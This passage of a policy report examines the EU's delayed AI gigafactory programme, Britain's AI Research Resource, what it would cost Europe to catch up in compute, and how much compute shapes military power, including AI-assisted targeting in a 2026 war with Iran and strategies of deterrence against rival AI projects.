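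The expressions of interest were not binding, although the Commission saw the response as a clear sign of momentum. The respondents' plans also averaged only about 39,000 chips each. The number of customers who had agreed to rent the machines would have been a better measure of demand.

The formal call for AI gigafactory bids was due in late 2025. It opened on 30 July 2026, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body. By 22 October nobody had submitted a bid, and the European Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That no bids had arrived three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts often wait until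 the last days.

The delays continued in November, when EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for medium-sized sites until 4 February 2027 because national governments needed more time to approve their share of the money. Bidders for the largest sites now have until 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. The Commission still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027. They would have up to 18 months after signing to begin operating, so the first gigafactory would probably open in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the announcement.

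Much of the public money is also uncertain. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution for each site:

| Type of site | Maximum number | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 4 | €100 million | €400 million |
| Large | 3 | €200 million | €800 million |

These limits add up to €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and national governments are expected to match them. Only the first phase has firm funding. The second depends on an EU budget that governments haven't yet agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays interviews with bidders. Public money is supposed to cover about a third of a project, but it pays only for chips, so investors have to pay for buildings,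 staff and electricity.

Bidders worry most about a lack of customers. They told the reporters that very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models. The rules require an even split between training and inference, while bidders put actual demand at about 30% training and 70% inference. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose* similarly concludes that only leading AI developers create enough work to fill sites of this kind, and that Europe has just one, the French company Mistral. A gigafactory would probably have to rely on many smaller customers, who need more support and are harder to sign up in advance.

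EuroHPC JU and 18 EU member states will buy computing time from the winners, which gives each site a first customer, but these buyers must then find researchers, companies and public bodies to use that time. The European technology think tank interface argues that the EU has treated a shortage of compute as the main reason for its weakness in AI and paid too little attention to who would use additional capacity.

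Some companies with their own customers have been less willing to wait for EU subsidies. The German retailer Schwarz is building a data centre near Berlin without them, while Deutsche Telekom will bid for a gigafactory only if industry and governments guarantee demand, according to The Next Web's *The EU's €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart*. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech network company, has already started on a site near Prague and will finish it even if its bid fails, e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports. If its bid succeeds, some of the subsidy will pay for capacity that Europe would have had anyway.

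As of early December 2026, the AI gigafactory programme has no machines running, but it could still succeed. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes several groups preparing bids, including one that would spread its chips across Finland, Sweden, Estonia and Latvia. EuroHPC JU has also put 12 supercomputers into service outside the programme.

### Britain's AI Research Resource

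Britain started smaller and had results sooner. Its AI Research Resource gives researchers, start-ups and public bodies free access to two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the much smaller Dawn in Cambridge. When Isambard-AI opened fully in July 2025, the programme's capacity rose from about 2 AI exaFLOPS (billion billion low-precision operations a second) to 21, equal to about 5,300 H100 chips.

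The consultancy London Economics called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" in an evaluation that Salmon describes. Universities ran 414 projects on the machines. About two-fifths of users said that access had led to a new innovation, product or service, and most thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of applying. These findings rely on the judgement of users who got access free. A companion study estimates that public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound spent, but the return on research spending is hard to measure so soon after a machine opens.

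Isambard-AI is much smaller than a frontier commercial cluster. It draws about 5 megawatts, while Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a frontier cluster of 100,000 chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, or 26 to 36 times as much. A frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips for about a year and a half, leaving none for other users. The machine therefore suits hundreds of modest projects much better than one attempt at a frontier model.

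Progress has been slower since the opening. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set a target of 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, at a cost of over £1 billion. In January 2026, ministers promised to increase capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring (DSIT, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). But at the end of April, the technology minister Narayan gave Parliament the same chip counts for Isambard-AI and Dawn as at the launch (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An unofficial tracker, *UK public-sector AI compute*, lists 22 exaFLOPS in service, about 5% of the target.

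The machines are also ageing. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th among the world's fastest supercomputers and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. If recent trends continue, even meeting the 2030 target wouldn't increase the British public resource's share of the world's compute. The target is a twentyfold increase over five years, or about 1.8-fold a year, while the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The targeted 420 exaFLOPS would equal about 106,000 H100s, roughly one large cluster by 2026 standards.

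That matters little if the aim is to support research. A more relevant warning sign is London Economics' finding that demand has begun to strain capacity since the government's Sovereign AI fund started giving start-ups time on the machines.

### Plans that began with users

The British, Indian and American programmes all had a use for their compute when it arrived. British scientists had been competing for time on oversubscribed public machines, Indian developers wanted models in local languages, and American companies had paying customers. The European gigafactory plan started by setting a data centre size large enough for frontier training, but few European companies train frontier models. In China, local officials had reason to attract data centres whether or not anyone nearby needed them, because construction counted towards economic growth.

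Free computing time nearly always attracts users, so high use doesn't prove that a programme is worth its cost. Some of Britain's 414 projects may have been worth less than the electricity they used. A gigafactory faces a harder test because it has to charge for computing time. The best evidence of value would be that, after the subsidy ends, users pay or produce something that others want.

A country that has built nothing loses years of benefit but can still buy newer chips, while a country with idle chips has already paid for machines that are losing value. By that measure, Europe's late start has so far cost less than China's early overbuilding. But waiting does harm if demand already exists, because a better chip in 2028 won't help European researchers and companies that can't get compute today.

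It is safer to build in stages and base each new purchase on how much the existing capacity is used. The EU has split its programme into two phases, but it asks investors to plan for the second without guaranteeing the money. Under its roadmap, Britain combines its own supercomputers with rented cloud capacity, which it can increase or cut more easily.

### What catching up would cost

Estimates of what it would cost Europe to catch up differ mainly because analysts define catching up differently. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, puts the figure at nearly $600 billion. Woodward and Rogoyski price a large AI data centre at about $40 billion a gigawatt, so that sum would buy roughly 15 gigawatts. Europe will have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026, according to Europe 2031, so the spending would bring its total to about 17. That is close to what the United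 States had in 2025, but American companies are still adding capacity.

An older estimate covers much more than AI. ECIPE's *The EU's Trillion Dollar Gap in ICT and Cloud Computing Capacities* estimates the gap between European and American investment in information technology and cloud services at $1.36 trillion. Closing it would cost between $157 billion and $1.2 trillion a year, or 0.8% to 6.4% of the EU's GDP, depending on the deadline.

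Europe 2031 forecasts that under current policy, Europe's share of the world's AI compute, measured by power capacity, will rise from about 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5% in 2031, even though its capacity will grow about tenfold to 21 gigawatts. In the more ambitious scenario, where Europe reaches 15%, most of the gain would come out of the United States' share, because chip factories are already working near their limits and chips sent to Europe can't go elsewhere.

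| Europe in 2031 | Share of world AI compute | Capacity | Cost of new capacity at $40 billion a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | Just over 5% | 21 GW | About $760 billion |
| Ambitious plan | 15% | About 56 GW | About $2.2 trillion |

The ambitious plan would therefore cost about $1.4 trillion more than current policy. Public funding for gigafactories, at up to €10 billion, is less than 1% of that, so private investors would have to provide nearly all of the money, and they would want to see customers first. The current-policy forecast optimistically assumes that companies will complete most of their announced projects, but its database may miss projects that aren't yet public.

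## Does compute decide military power?

Compute can help armed forces act faster, but it doesn't decide who wins. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and Iran has almost none, yet by late November 2026, after nearly nine months of war, the United States had not clearly won. Compute could matter much more if AI took over military research, but that is still a forecast.

### Three military uses

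Armed forces can use compute to run AI in operations, to design weapons and plan campaigns, and to speed up research into new military technology. Governments publish very little about how much compute each of these uses takes, so outsiders can only estimate it roughly.

Running AI in military operations probably takes little compute. Suppose a model reads 10 million tokens of intelligence for each target and an armed force considers 1,000 targets a day. If an H100 processes 400 tokens a second, the work needs about 290 chips. Ten times as much reading would take 2,900 chips, about half the number in Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer. Analysing satellite images and drone video would add to this, but it's hard to say how much. A drone that recognises targets by itself can run a small model on an onboard chip.

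Designing weapons can take more compute. El Capitan, a supercomputer that the United States uses to simulate its nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each with roughly the H100's rated speed. Together they provide about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though the comparison is loose because nuclear simulations need high-precision arithmetic, which H100-equivalents don't measure. Yet American and Soviet scientists designed hydrogen bombs in the 1950s with computers far weaker than a modern phone. There is even less evidence on planning campaigns. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) reported that the data-analysis company Palantir expects language models to suggest military strategies in future, but that they could not yet do so.

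Automating military research could take far more compute than either. If one H100-equivalent does the work of about three people, as in the earlier data-centre example, a billion AI scientists would need about 320 million H100-equivalents, 16 times the world's stock at the end of 2025. If they used a tenth as many tokens per hour of work, they would need 32 million. So a country's total compute might limit how fast it could develop new weapons, even though it hardly limits how many targets it can process.

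### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund focused on AI, argued in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The reasoning can be written as:

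lead in military technology = lead in time × speed-up in military progress

If progress became ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of progress at the old pace. America's seven-month lead over China would equal almost six years.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost over 3,000.

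Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough if AI improved itself very quickly. The leader could use superhuman hacking to shut down a rival's forces before building many new weapons of its own. He admits that unknown "frictions" could slow all this down, but doubts they would save a country that was years behind.

### From an idea to a trained force

New research helps an army only after engineers turn it into weapons, factories build them and troops learn to use them. Suppose a weapon takes ten years to research, five to put into production and three to bring into service. If AI makes the research ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 18 years to nine. Military progress is then only twice as fast, so a two-year lead equals four years of progress at the old pace, not the 20 it would equal if every stage were ten times faster.

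Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production too. If they cut production to one year, the weapon would take five years in total, and a two-year lead would be worth about seven years. For the lead to be worth 20 years, AI would have to speed up every stage tenfold, including physical tests and training. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because an AI system can write and copy an attack without a factory. They may be the most direct way to turn compute into military power, although defenders can also use AI to find and fix their weaknesses.

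The Gulf War comparison also leaves out these later stages. The coalition's stealth aircraft had been in service since 1983, its crews had trained for years, and the coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that the one-sided result came from better technology combined with a large difference in skill. A country that had invented better weapons a year earlier would have had only part of that advantage.

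Aschenbrenner goes further and argues that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its missiles, and factories would turn out thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. But such an attack would have to work almost perfectly. If the leader had a 95% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, it would have only about a 60% chance of destroying them all. A rival that saw this coming could also add decoys and missiles. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, includes a dispute over whether advanced AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive weapons available to more people.

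### Which military leads last?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new way of fighting, armed forces need both money and the ability to change how they recruit, train and operate. A rich country can therefore buy the equipment and still fail to benefit from it.

His cases had very different results. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise, so few countries copied the American fleet. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most chose to counter it with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons were also expensive but required less reorganisation, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. The dreadnought, a new kind of battleship that Britain launched in 1906, helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany didn't have a large, outdated fleet to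 replace.

Armed forces probably need to reorganise more to use AI than to use nuclear weapons, so chips may not be the main obstacle. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI to the combustion engine and electricity, which have many uses, rather than to a particular weapon. An armed force would have to rebuild its databases, training and chain of command around AI. The ability to reorganise is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure their flexibility when studying the spread of suicide bombing, but critics on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF think their size would be a better measure.

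Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that some military leads may last because modern weapons have become too complex for rivals to copy easily, even with stolen designs. Much of the necessary knowledge belongs to teams that have spent years designing, testing and building similar weapons. Germany soon matched Britain's dreadnoughts, but a century later China struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive cyber espionage.

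This supports the idea that a lead in making weapons can last, but not that an early stock of compute creates one. The American advantage in fighters came from decades of practice. AI might even weaken that advantage if models could supply some of the engineering knowledge that trailing countries lack.

Aschenbrenner himself doubts that such knowledge would protect a lead in AI. He thinks someone could explain the key algorithms in an hour-long call and that China could steal a finished model, so he wants American developers to tighten their security. China would still need enough chips to run a stolen model at scale. In 2024 he expected electricity to limit the largest clusters more than chips would, which would have favoured China. Since then, however, a chip shortage has seriously constrained China.

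### Maven in the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, provides some evidence of what AI does for a much stronger military. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, then suggests targets and ways to attack them. A Pentagon official quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said Maven replaced the eight or nine systems that commanders used to consult. Albergotti reports that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

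The United States and Israel hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted over 13,000 targets hit by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a similar CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks.

It is less clear how many of these targets AI selected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Albergotti's sources say the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while human analysts had built lists of fixed ones over decades. Nobody can rerun the campaign without Maven to see how much difference it made.

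In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz, although the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Palantir sells a system that cuts the time between detecting a target and destroying it from hours to seconds, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, says such a system makes an adversary obsolete. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

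Iran has responded like the navies that bought submarines instead of aircraft carriers. On 1 March an Iranian attack drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. American and allied forces intercepted most of Iran's attacks in the opening hours but never detected this drone, according to an Army report described in CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. A survivor complained to Congress that the post had no dedicated protection against drones. More compute might have helped detect the drone, but it couldn't have replaced the missing defences.

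The war also showed that a government can have compute at home and still face limits on how it uses the models that run on it. The Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The United States could turn to OpenAI and other developers, but a country with only one frontier developer would have no domestic replacement.

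### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The school had once been part of a military base. Multiple news organisations have cited American officials who confirm that US forces were involved, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

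Accounts of AI's role conflict. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts, who had missed both changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that outdated intelligence and reliance on AI-assisted targeting both contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

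There is more agreement that the intelligence was old. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and its replacement is years late. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who say senior commanders also bypassed warnings that their intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

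An internet search could have revealed the school, so a shortage of compute was hardly the problem. The military had not connected its databases or made sure that someone acted on the warnings. In Horowitz's theory, organisational failures of this kind limit what new technology can do.

Speed increases the harm from such failures. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that strikes 20 a day makes one mistake every five days, while a force that strikes 1,000 makes ten a day. Reviewers would have to become more accurate as the pace increased to keep the number of mistakes level. Pentagon data from 2024, reported in Air Force Times, suggest that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models may do much better, but at these accuracy rates a fast system still needed careful checking.

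The military was also slow to learn from the strike. As of early July, according to Cohen's sources, commanders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI tools can't know whether they are making things better or worse.

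### When rivals expect a permanent lead

A government that expects its rival to gain permanent dominance has a reason to race, sabotage the rival's AI or attack first. Suppose it considers permanent subordination a loss of 100 and a war to prevent it a loss of 20. If an attack were sure to work, attacking would seem worthwhile if the government thought the rival had more than a 20% chance of gaining dominance. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the threshold would be 40%. But if the government expected the rival's lead to be temporary and considered that a loss of only 10, attacking would never be worthwhile. Belief in a lasting lead can therefore cause a war even if the lead would have been temporary.

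Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, including by disabling a rival's AI clusters before it can build better defences. He considers arms control unstable because a country could gain a huge advantage by secretly breaking an agreement. He proposes that the United States and its allies secure a lead of about two years, after which he expects rivals to see that they have lost and accept a deal. But rivals would have the most reason to attack while that lead was opening up.

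In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect threats of sabotage to restrain the race for superintelligence, because no major power would let a rival gain sole control of it. A threatened state could spy on its rival's projects, then launch cyberattacks on training runs, and finally bomb data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they advise governments to state what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

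Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this strategy threatens an attack to stop a rival's progress. Governments would have to decide when a rival had gone too far, without a signal as clear as a missile launch. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments could easily misjudge this, because data centres and chips reveal little about advances in algorithms.

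Anthropic's 2026 models strengthen that objection, because about 32,000 H100s could have trained most of them in three months each. A cluster that size would be much harder for rivals to identify than a gigawatt campus. Bombing it might also achieve little, since the developer could keep copies of its models and methods elsewhere.

Data centres are nevertheless becoming military targets. Clancy and Naugle report that Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March. Iran then threatened to destroy the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi and named Microsoft, Google and Nvidia among the companies it might attack, but it hadn't carried out those threats when Clancy and Naugle wrote. They expect rivals to target each other's electricity, water and skilled workers as well as their chips. A country can protect its AI by spreading compute over many sites, but rivals would then find it harder to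 check that the country isn't racing for superintelligence.
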